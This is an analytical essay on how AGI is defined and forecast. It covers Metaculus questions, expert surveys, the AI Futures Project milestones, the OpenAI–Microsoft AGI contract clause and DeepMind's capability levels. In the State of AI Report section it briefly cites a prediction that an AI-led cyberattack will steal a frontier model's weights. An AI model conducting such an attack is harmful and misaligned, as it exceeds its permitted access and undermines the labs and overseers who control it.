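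Even a machine that the four judges can't tell from a person could fail such a test by chance. If the judges guess, each has a 50% chance of picking the machine as the human, so the probability that it fools at least two of them is 11/16, or about 69%. The question requires a system to pass "reliably" without specifying how often, and a single contest couldn't establish that.

A credible statement from a developer would avoid this wait, but OpenAI or Google would gain little from announcing that a new model can play a forty-year-old video game. Without an announcement, forecasters have to predict when a researcher or hobbyist will test the model.

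### How the forecasts moved

In 2023 the median forecast for the weakly general question was January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. That was about 25 years earlier than the forecast in early 2020. January 2026 passed with the question still open. The table shows the medians since the start of 2025.

| When | Weakly general AI | Time until then | General AI |
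|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | | | April 2030 |
| July 2025 | May 2, 2027 | 22 months | |
| August 2025 | April 19, 2027 | 20 months | |
| End of October 2025 | October 17, 2027 | 24 months | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | | | September 2032 |
| June 20, 2026 | June 23, 2028 | 24 months | February 2033 |
| October 26, 2026 | September 3, 2027 | 10 months | November 8, 2030 |

In July 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (Anthony, 2020) gave a 25% chance of a date before December 28, 2025 and a 25% chance of one after May 9, 2030. The August figures were almost the same. By the end of October the median date was half a year later, and by June 2026 it had moved another eight months later. The median therefore stayed about two years away for that whole year.

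The median forecast for the general question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020), also moved later, from 2030 at the start of 2025 to 2033. It then returned to close to 2030.

On October 26, 2026, the middle half of the weakly general forecast ran from September 23, 2026 to November 1, 2029, and that of the general forecast from March 26, 2028 to October 2036. The first of these dates had already passed, but this needn't be a mistake, since the question can resolve to a past date. The figures may also date from July, in which case they don't reflect GPT-6 Astra.

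### The criteria or the word AGI

People who use these forecasts disagree about what the forecasters were predicting. Some think that most forecasters predict when the written criteria will be met. Metaculus users earn points under those criteria and are used to questions whose small print differs from the title. A trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a market inspired by the Metaculus question, cited Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement of a unified system as reasons for betting against it. If most forecasters reason like this, quoting the median as a date for AGI in any wider sense is misleading.

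Others doubt that most of the roughly 1,800 forecasters have read the detailed criteria, or think that they treat the tests as stand-ins for the idea in the title. The factors that users listed as relevant to the weakly general question give this view some support. In October 2025, the top factors included a war over Taiwan, contracts for computing power, delays to the electricity grid and an AI becoming a student at an arts university in Vienna. None was about the SAT or an Atari game. But a war would delay almost any event in AI, and only 27 people voted on the most popular factor, so the list is weak evidence of how the other forecasters interpret the question.

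A third Metaculus forecast makes the numbers harder to reconcile. It has a median of 28.1 months between weak AGI and the first superintelligence. Adding that to September 2027, the median date for weak AGI, gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for a general AI system. This sum is inexact because medians don't add up exactly, and only 357 people answered the question about superintelligence. Taken literally, the forecasts put superintelligence before the first demonstration that an AI can pass the tests for a general AI system, which include building a model Ferrari. This is possible if nobody runs the tests, but it seems more likely that different groups of forecasters had different events in mind.

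The changes over time don't settle the matter either. A forecast that stays two years away suggests that forecasters are waiting for somebody to run a test. But after June 2026 the weakly general median moved almost ten months earlier and the general one more than two years earlier, although nobody had revived the Loebner Prize or assembled the car. News about better models would move both forecasters who were thinking of AGI in general and those who expected the new models to pass the remaining tests.

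People also disagree about whether the harder list is hard enough. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* will resolve "yes" if its author finds it absurd to call the system that settles the general question an AGI. He will consider whether the system has basic limitations that would stop it from running a company or developing new medicines. Only seven traders took part, and they put the chance at 76%. Researchers could separate the effect of the criteria from the effect of the label by asking comparable groups of people differently worded questions, as some surveys of AI researchers have done.

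## Expert surveys in which the wording moves the date

In October 2023, AI Impacts, the group that reconstructed Kurzweil's calculation of 2045, asked AI researchers in two ways when machines would be able to outdo people at everything. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 when the question was about tasks and by 2116 when it was about jobs, although the two questions describe nearly the same event.

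### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the answers of 2,778 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before. One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other was about "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions, respondents were told to ignore cases where being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

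Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can do every occupation that way too. Full automation of labor should therefore come at the same time as high-level machine intelligence or earlier, but its forecast date is 69 years later.

AI Impacts had 1,714 usable answers about tasks and 774 about jobs. It assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held much the same beliefs about AI progress, and different beliefs can't explain the gap. Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part. If they were unusually optimistic about AI, both dates may be too early, but this would not explain why the dates are so far apart.

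Grace and colleagues also randomly assigned people to one of two question formats. Half were given three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated how many years it would take to reach each one. The other half were given three future dates and estimated the probability for each. The researchers fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. The combined date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

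This method gives skeptics a lot of influence. Suppose two of three people see a 60% chance of success by 2045 and the third sees none. The average is 40%, so the combined date falls after 2045, even though most of the group thinks success by then is more likely than not.

AI Impacts had asked the same two questions in earlier surveys.

| Survey | Every task | Every job | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
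| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

A gap that appears in three surveys is unlikely to be an accident of sampling. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for tasks moved one year earlier, while the date for jobs moved 28 years later. Both moved earlier in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT, but the date for tasks moved by only 13 years. Asking about jobs instead of tasks changed the date by about five times that much.

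The combined forecasts gave a 10% chance by 2027 for tasks and by 2037 for jobs, a much smaller gap in years than at 50%. Counted from 2023, though, the job dates are 3.5 to 4 times as far away as the task dates at both probabilities.

### What could explain the gap

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. If the two questions describe the same event, it is a framing effect, meaning that people respond to the description as well as to the event. The same survey contains a clear case of this. People given fixed probabilities put the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, and people given fixed dates put it 34 years away, although both groups had read the same definition. Since the form of the question alone doubled the time, it is less surprising that a new description nearly quadrupled it.

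People may also have missed how closely the events are connected. A job involves deciding which tasks to do and fitting them together. These are tasks too, so "every task" includes them, but not everyone will have read the phrase that strictly. Someone who didn't could imagine machines that do each task well but can't do the whole job.

Another difference between the questionnaires is that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Someone who sees a one in five chance that a war or some other disaster will permanently stop AI progress would lower a 50% forecast to 40% once they included that risk. The combined forecast for jobs takes 79 years to rise from 10% to 50%, or about half a percentage point per year. At that rate, a ten-point drop corresponds to a delay of about twenty years, which is large but less than a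 third of the gap.

Before dating the automation of all jobs, respondents also had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and date that too. These questions draw attention to the jobs that are hardest to automate, which determine when all jobs can be automated. Someone who reads only "every task" may picture ordinary office work. If this is the main cause of the gap, 2116 is the more carefully considered date. AI Impacts could test this by putting similar questions before the one about tasks.

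Another result from the survey favors the earlier date. AI Impacts asked researchers how far their own area had come toward human-level performance since they started working in it. Extrapolating from their answers gave a median of 19 more years to reach that level, close to the 24 years for all tasks and far from the 93 for all jobs. But each answer covered only one area of AI, which is much narrower than the full range of human jobs.

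Most of the researchers may have had no settled opinion. Only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. In its *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, cites the survey's framing effects as a sign that most experts have not thought much about forecasting AGI.

### A panel that forecasts its own opinion

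The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey in which the same people answer questions repeatedly. The panel consists of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The eighth round ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, and included a question about AGI.

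According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), an AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

1. It can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The comparison is with human performance in 2025.
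2. Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

The word "every" makes this criterion stricter than a summary such as "90% of non-physical work" suggests. A system that did all the work of accountants and programmers but only 80% of the work of judges would not meet it.

The median expert gave a date of 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Both dates assume that the event happens before 2100, which both groups gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the experts' chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 50% = 40%, and by 2065, their 75% date, it is 0.8 × 75% = 60%. The chance therefore reaches 50% in roughly 2057, so 2050 is about seven years too early to quote as the year by which experts think AGI is more likely than not.

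The LEAP panelists forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that an AGI exists, not when one will first exist. The panel therefore decides whether the event has happened, a role no one had in the AI Impacts survey, but it may be slow to agree. A panelist who expects AGI in 2040 and expects colleagues to need five years to accept it should answer 2045. Readers of an earlier LEAP report criticized how it presented answers to a question of this type, and the institute revised the report.

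A footnote in the institute's summary gives a second definition of the event, as the first year in which a commercial system exceeds top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best person is harder than beating the 90th percentile, and the footnote sets no limit on cost. Readers could take 2050 as the date of either event.

The panel also dated a much easier event. METR measures AI models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, where length is the time a human expert needs. The median LEAP expert expected a model to succeed at 80% of eight-hour tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Each group's AGI date is about twenty years later. Since the same panel gave both dates, nearly all of that difference comes from the choice of event.

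The superforecasters may still be too cautious about both. When the survey opened, the best model could complete tasks of an hour and a half at that success rate, and the median superforecaster expected this to reach 3.5 hours by the end of 2026. METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview on May 8, before the survey closed.

### From an automated coder to superintelligence

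The AI Futures Project avoids relying on one event by dating five.

| Milestone | Condition |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming |
| Superhuman AI researcher | AI can do all AI research and development, so human researchers are obsolete |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | It is ahead of the company's best researcher by twice as much as that person is ahead of the median one |
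| Top-expert-dominating AI | It is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | It is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

In its charts, the group uses "AGI" to mean top-expert-dominating AI. An automated coder could arrive well before such an AI and be no help with law or medicine.

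Two of the group's forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, publish separate dates from the same model. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder is mid-2028 and Lifland's is mid-2030. They use the same definition, so the two-year gap must come from their beliefs. In a comment for the AI Futures Project, Lifland described much of the disagreement as intuition. Kokotajlo feels that progress in coding agents will lead to an automated coder in 2027 or 2028, while Lifland thinks it will take longer.

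Kokotajlo's median had been late 2029 three months earlier. He moved it partly because he now thought that, to count as an automated coder, an AI would need to handle tasks that take a person one year, where he had previously required three. The standard is still whether the company would rather lose its programmers or its AI, although his change of belief about what meets it can look like a change of definition.

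The group's forecasts also show how much one person's date depends on the event chosen. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 60% chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within three years, and a 30% chance within one. With Kokotajlo's estimates, the model gave a median gap of about one year. Replacing his estimate of how fast AI improves at choosing research directions with Lifland's raised the median to 1.75 years.

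Which of two forecasters has "shorter timelines" can depend on the milestone. In the LessWrong discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one commenter expected the automated coder sooner than Lifland did, but top-expert-dominating AI later.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, held the date fixed and varied the event. For the end of 2026 she gave these chances:

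- 10% for near-full automation of AI research. The leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its rate of progress.
- 5% for an AI that beats the world's leading expert in any domain, in comparable time and at comparable cost.
- 2.5% for AI systems that could survive and multiply indefinitely if all humans died.

The chance falls by a factor of four when only the event changes. Cotra's second event has almost the same name as the AI Futures Project's fourth milestone, but hers requires the AI to beat the leading expert and limits the cost.

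Even careful forecasters can get the order of events wrong. A reader of the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update quoted Kokotajlo's medians as November 2028 for top-expert-dominating AI and December 2028 for the superhuman AI researcher. An AI as good as top experts at virtually everything should already be as good as the top AI researchers, so the second date should not be later than the first. The inconsistency is the same kind as the one between tasks and jobs, but the gap is one month instead of 69 years.

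### Separating the event from the belief

Let *D*(*A*, *x*) be the date that forecaster *A* gives for event *x*. When *A* dates event *x* and *B* dates event *y*, the difference between the two dates has two parts:

*D*(*A*, *x*) − *D*(*B*, *y*) = [*D*(*A*, *x*) − *D*(*A*, *y*)] + [*D*(*A*, *y*) − *D*(*B*, *y*)]

The first bracket measures the effect of the event, since the person is fixed, and the second measures the effect of belief, since the event is fixed. Separating the two effects requires *D*(*A*, *y*), the date *A* would give for *B*'s event, but usually nobody has asked *A* for it. The two Metaculus medians, three years apart, have this problem because different people may have answered the two questions. Random assignment, as in the AI Impacts survey, is the best substitute for asking the same people both questions. It can even be better, since a person who sees both may adjust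 the second answer to fit the first.

The LEAP experts' date of 2050 is more than twenty years later than Kokotajlo's median of November 2028 for top-expert-dominating AI. Nobody asked the LEAP experts about that milestone. The LEAP definition requires less ability, because an AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would also beat a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all of them. On ability alone, its date should therefore be earlier. If the experts had dated Kokotajlo's milestone, they might well have disagreed with him by even more.

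Some other conditions work in the opposite direction. LEAP's system must be on sale at a limited price, and most of the panel must recognize it. The AI Futures Project clarified in August that its forecasts assume progress as fast as technically feasible, while a LEAP expert has to allow for laws or a war that slow AI down. An expert who expected a twenty-year pause could agree with Kokotajlo about the technology and still answer 2050. Unless experts expect a delay of about that length, most of the difference between the forecasts must come from beliefs about progress.

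Forecasters who expect slow progress have the most reason to say exactly which event they are dating, because their milestones are further apart. Lifland thinks that going from the automated coder to superintelligence will probably take less than three years, so choosing the wrong milestone would change his date little. The LEAP experts expect twenty years between eight-hour software tasks and AGI. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey also expected slow progress. Their median chance of AI vastly better than humans at all professions was 10% two years after high-level machine intelligence and 60% thirty years after it.

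In August, a commenter on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) pointed out that Lifland's and Kokotajlo's predictions still had not come closer together, although Kokotajlo's median for top-expert-dominating AI was less than two and a half years away. Because they have agreed on which event they are predicting, they can at least find out who was right.

### "AGI 2027" without a definition

In *State of AI Report 2026*, the investor Nathan Benaich (2026) listed predictions for the following year. One is that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a closed frontier model from a leading lab. Another is that an autonomous AI team will beat human-led model research with equal time and computing power. A third is just "AGI 2027", with no definition, so it is unclear whether someone has to build an AGI that year, announce one or persuade other people that a system is one.

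The probability of AGI by the end of 2027 could be almost anything, depending on the definition. For anyone who counts the first large language models as AGI, this prediction has already come true, as has Kurzweil's for 2029. By the AI Futures Project's definition, the probability is about 23%, if the reader who quoted Kokotajlo's forecast did so correctly. The LEAP experts gave their event only about a 20% chance by 2039, so their probability for 2027 must be much lower.

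The State of AI Report grades its own predictions each year. Of the ten from 2025, it counted two as hits, three as misses and five as partly right. If half of the predictions can be graded "partial", a grader can easily find a sense in which "AGI 2027" was partly right too. A wrong grade would at most do some damage to Benaich's credibility, but OpenAI and Microsoft had used the term AGI in a contract, where their rights could depend on how it was defined.

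## The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

From 2019 until April 2026, Microsoft stood to lose rights worth billions of dollars if OpenAI achieved AGI. By comparison, Kurzweil and Kapor bet only $20,000. The two companies rewrote the terms several times and finally replaced the AGI condition with a date.

OpenAI and Microsoft published summaries of their 2025 and 2026 terms, and a court case made the 2019 contract public. Outsiders know the 2023 terms mainly from press reports about documents that OpenAI gave to investors.

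### The charter's definition

The charter that OpenAI adopted in 2018 defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, a chatbot that won Kurzweil his bet would not qualify unless it could also do most of the work people are paid to do.

The definition isn't operational because it doesn't specify how to count work or which humans the system has to outperform. Suppose desk work accounts for 40% of working hours but 60% of wages. A system that does all desk work better than people but does no physical work would then do most work if we count wages, but less than half if we count hours.

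In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, which announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he had co-founded. According to Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, the contract repeats the charter's definition but refers to "a highly autonomous system" in the singular. The change could have mattered in a dispute, because a collection of specialized programs that together outperform people at most work might satisfy the charter but would not be a single system.

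### The board as judge

VentureBeat quotes OpenAI's statement that the board of its nonprofit parent would determine when the company had attained AGI, and that such a system would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". IP (intellectual property) here mainly means the models and the methods for making them. By this account, Microsoft would have kept its license to older models but had no right to the AGI.

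OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early, since it could then keep its best system to itself. Microsoft had a reason to deny that any system was an AGI, however capable. The technology writer Siegler called the board's role a huge conflict of interest.

Declaring AGI too early would also have hurt OpenAI, which depended on Microsoft for money and computers. Court documents examined by GeekWire show that Microsoft contributed 85% of the limited partners' capital in 2019, which gave it an effective veto over changes to OpenAI's structure. The right to declare AGI was probably more useful to OpenAI as a bargaining chip. The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030* reports that in 2025 Microsoft was withholding its approval for OpenAI's restructuring because it wanted the clause removed, and OpenAI was refusing to drop it.

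### The profit test of 2023

Microsoft invested another $10 billion in 2023, and the new agreement reportedly contained a second definition of AGI. The blogger Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a report by the news site The Information, which had seen the investor documents. According to the report, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. This maximum existed because OpenAI capped its investors' returns, though Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote in a 2019 email that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies.

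According to a later report by The Information, which The Decoder summarizes, the agreement called the new standard "Sufficient AGI", and Microsoft's part of the maximum was $92 billion at the time. OpenAI's board only had to find the system capable of earning the money, but Microsoft had to approve the method. This report describes the test as an addition to the original clause, whereas the earlier one describes it as the only way to achieve AGI.

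Evidence in Musk's lawsuit supports the amount, but not the wording of the clause. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion. GeekWire reports that a footnote showed the $92 billion growing by 20% a year from 2025, which would bring it to about $132 billion after two increases and $191 billion after four. If the threshold for AGI rose with it, a system able to earn $150 billion for Microsoft would qualify after the second increase but not after the fourth, even though it was no less capable.

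Defining AGI by forecast profits makes little sense as a measure of intelligence, but it was a reasonable way to protect an investor. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights until OpenAI's technology was good enough to earn Microsoft its full return. The definition gave OpenAI an incentive to forecast high profits and Microsoft an incentive to insist on a cautious method. Microsoft's position was awkward because a forecast that made its investment look excellent could also end its rights. OpenAI could hardly have made a convincing case that it met the definition at the time, since it was losing money and, according to The Decoder, did not expect its first annual profit until 2029.

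The same article cites a source who said Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. This is hard to reconcile with the other accounts, unless a declaration would have ended only Microsoft's exclusive rights but not its access. If the source was right, OpenAI had much less to gain from declaring AGI before 2030.

### Two systems that split the definitions

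Suppose OpenAI builds a system that does 60% of all paid work better than people, whether we count hours or wages. Several rivals soon sell equally good systems, and competition pushes the price down almost to the cost of running them. OpenAI takes in $200 billion a year from its system and spends $195 billion on it. The system meets the charter's definition, but after ten years it has made a profit of only $50 billion, half of the reported threshold.

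It would reach $100 billion in twenty years. The press reports mention no time limit, and without one almost any business that stays profitable would pass eventually. Whoever designed the method for Microsoft's approval would have had to choose a period, and that choice could have decided the result.

Suppose instead that OpenAI builds a shopping assistant with two billion users and makes $10 a year in advertising profit from each of them. That is $20 billion a year, or $100 billion in five years. The assistant can't keep a company's accounts, plan a building or work for an hour without supervision. It passes the profit test but falls far short of the charter's definition of AGI.

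The ability to earn $100 billion is therefore neither a necessary nor a sufficient sign of AGI in the charter's sense. Profit depends on rivals, prices and the cost of computers as well as on what the system can do. If a competitor gave away an equally good assistant, a system that had counted as AGI might no longer be able to earn $100 billion, and it would then stop counting as AGI even though it had not changed.

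The reports leave unclear whether the contract required a system to meet both definitions or only one. Each of these two systems would have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights if meeting either definition was enough, but not if a system had to meet both.

### The expert panel of October 2025

The companies settled their dispute over the restructuring on October 28, 2025. OpenAI's for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated mission as well as profit, and Microsoft held about 27% of it. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) published, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. The table compares these terms with those OpenAI (2026) announced six months later. Azure is Microsoft's cloud computing service, and an API lets other companies' software use the models.

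| Right or payment | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's license for models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusive license, and Azure as the only cloud for the API | Until AGI | Ended |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
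| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI from its revenue | Not mentioned | Ended |

The October terms had already made AGI much less important. Microsoft would keep the models until 2032 whatever the panel decided, and it was now free to build an AGI of its own. A finding of AGI would still have ended its exclusive position and its share of OpenAI's revenue, reportedly 20%. But Microsoft owned 27% of OpenAI, so if each dollar OpenAI stopped paying it raised OpenAI's value by a dollar, Microsoft would have lost only about 73 cents per dollar.

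OpenAI could no longer end the payments alone, but the panel could only verify a declaration that OpenAI had made. If OpenAI had built an AGI and chosen not to declare it, the published terms gave nobody else a way to start the process.

It is unclear what the panel would have measured. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* criticized the companies because they had not published the panel's criteria or named its members. Kurzweil and Kapor had at least specified how to choose their committee and what the machine had to do. Siegler asked how a panel could define AGI when the companies could not.

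The 2025 restructuring also affected the profit test, because it removed the caps on Microsoft's returns and the reported threshold was the sum of such caps. The companies must therefore have written a fixed amount into the contract, changed the test or left it without a number. On February 27, 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI "remains the same". They did not give the definition, so outsiders could not tell whether the panel would apply the charter's wording, the profit test or both.

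The heads of both companies expressed opinions about AGI that suited their interests. In 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested that it was within sight. Satya Nadella of Microsoft dismissed such claims as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said the real test would be 10% annual growth in the world economy, a far more distant event. Either man may have been sincere, but an outsider can't learn much from a judgment worth billions to the person making it. Altman's remark in August 2025 that AGI was "not a super useful term" is more informative, since OpenAI's contract still gave it rights if AGI arrived.

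The negotiators had also considered replacing AGI with superintelligence, according to The Information. This would have benefited Microsoft by postponing the event, but the companies would still have had to agree on how to recognize superintelligence.

### A date instead of an event

Under the terms of April 27, 2026, OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison inferred from the quoted phrase that the AGI clause was no longer in effect. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) concluded that the panel had been dropped too. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has since confirmed that there is "no contractual AGI triggering anymore", according to TechTrenches, which quotes Axios.

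The companies did not publish the total cap, but The Information put it at $38 billion. At a 20% revenue share, OpenAI would reach this cap after $190 billion of revenue. The payments stop at the end of 2030 or when they reach the cap, whichever comes first, and an accountant can check both. Neither company now gains or loses anything under this contract if OpenAI declares AGI, although OpenAI may still hope that a declaration would impress customers and investors.

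It is a little surprising that the companies dropped the clause, because people who disagree about when something will happen often have a reason to make a contract depend on it. Suppose OpenAI pays Microsoft $10 billion a year until the panel verifies AGI, which OpenAI expects to take two years and Microsoft expects to take ten. OpenAI expects to pay $20 billion and Microsoft expects to receive $100 billion, so both like the deal. With a fixed term of five years, OpenAI pays $50 billion, which is $30 billion more than it expected and $50 billion less than Microsoft expected. If both trusted their own forecasts and the panel, they should have kept the clause.

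OpenAI and Microsoft may have given up the clause because they didn't trust the panel, or because a payment with no known end date is a nuisance in itself. Exame linked the new terms to OpenAI's plans to go public, and investors would want to know how long a fifth of the revenue would go to Microsoft. Each side also got something in return. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the talks began because OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft thought might breach their contract. OpenAI got permission to use any cloud, and Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models. Foley's *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (2026) quotes an analyst who thought both companies benefited from depending less on a single partner.

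The removal is therefore good evidence that the companies preferred a fixed date to an event they expected to argue about, but not that nobody could define the event. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition, which specifies a percentile of professionals, a share of tasks and a limit on cost, shows that a standard much like the charter's can be made far more precise. A contract could have used such a definition and named a laboratory to run the tests, but the companies would still have had to pay for the tests and risk losing, both of which a fixed date avoids. The 2030 date is not a forecast, because Microsoft and OpenAI could agree on it without agreeing on whether or when AGI will arrive.

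One of OpenAI's commitments still depends on AGI. In its charter, the company promises to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project shares its values, cares about safety and comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Applying this requires a forecast, and the charter does not say who would make it. OpenAI's *Our structure*, which describes the present board's powers, does not say who determines that AGI has arrived either. If OpenAI decides, it has an incentive to deny that a rival is close so that it can keep competing, which is the reverse of its incentive under the Microsoft contract.

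## Scores that replace a single event with a profile of abilities

A bet or contract needs a yes-or-no answer, but researchers who only want to describe a system's capability can grade it instead. Google DeepMind has proposed a set of ranked levels, and a group led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety has proposed a percentage. Both let researchers describe a system as partway to AGI, but the grade still depends on which abilities count, which people the machine has to match and how to combine the results.

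### DeepMind's ladder of levels

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates a system by how well it does a task compared with people (performance) and by the range of tasks it can do (generality). Shane Legg, who proposed the name AGI to Goertzel, co-wrote the paper. The examples in the table come from the 2023 paper.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
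|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | | Calculators | People doing small tasks through a website |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None yet |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
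| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

Morris and colleagues have since renamed level 4 "Exceptional". A general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The chatbots of 2023 could write short essays at the Competent level but did most tasks at the Emerging level, so they counted as "Emerging AGI".

A system's percentile depends on which people it is compared with. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 adults play chess, and a program beats 50 of the players and all 900 non-players. It would rate as Expert among all adults, at the 95th percentile, but only as Competent among the players, at the 50th. Morris and colleagues use the skilled group, so they would compare a system's English writing only with that of adults who are fluent in English. This is a high standard for a general system, because hardly anyone is in the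 top half of skilled programmers, translators and tax advisers at once. A Competent AGI would therefore have a wider range of skills than any person.

Rival definitions of AGI correspond to different levels of the ladder. Morris and colleagues put Agüera y Arcas's view, that language models are already AGIs, at the Emerging level, and the definition in OpenAI's charter at the Virtuoso level. They think the Competent level fits most older definitions best. Two people could therefore agree on a chatbot's level and still disagree about whether to call it an AGI, so they would have to choose a level before they could settle a bet.

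### The missing task list

Morris and colleagues did not say which tasks a general system must be able to do. *AGI Defined*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, criticized them for providing neither a list of tasks nor a method for choosing them. They had acknowledged the gap, but thought nobody could list everything a general intelligence can do, and called for a "living benchmark" to which testers would keep adding tasks.

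They also declined to set the share of tasks a system must pass. They expected it to be very high but below 100%, because people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and a system matches unskilled people on all of them. It reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on 92 tasks, the 90th on 75 and the 99th on 55.

| Share of tasks required | Level of the system |
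|---|---|
| More than 50% | Virtuoso AGI |
| 70% | Expert AGI |
| 90% | Competent AGI |
| 95% | Emerging AGI |

The same results put the system on four different levels, depending on a number that nobody has chosen.

This scheme has only two grades of generality, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized this as too crude. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they proposed several levels instead.

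### DeepMind's cognitive profile

In March 2026 a DeepMind team that again included Morris and Legg published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). The paper divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. Testers would give a system and a large sample of people the same unpublished tasks under the same conditions. For each faculty, they would then calculate the percentage of those people the system outperforms.

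The sample would represent all adults with at least an upper secondary education, whether or not they are skilled at the task. If these adults resemble the 1,000 adults in the chess example, the program would move from the 50th percentile to the 95th without playing any better.

Burnell and colleagues do not say which profile would count as AGI. They describe one system that is above the median in all ten faculties and another that reaches the 99th percentile in all ten, and they would want further scrutiny even of the second. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten. Human abilities are positively correlated, so the true share is higher, but even a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties would raise it only to about one in eleven.

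So far the profiles describe only hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public competition to develop new tests.

### Ten abilities from human intelligence tests

Hendrycks's group had already scored two real systems. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The writer Benjamin Todd contrasts their list of abilities with DeepMind's vaguer "wide range" of tasks in Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*

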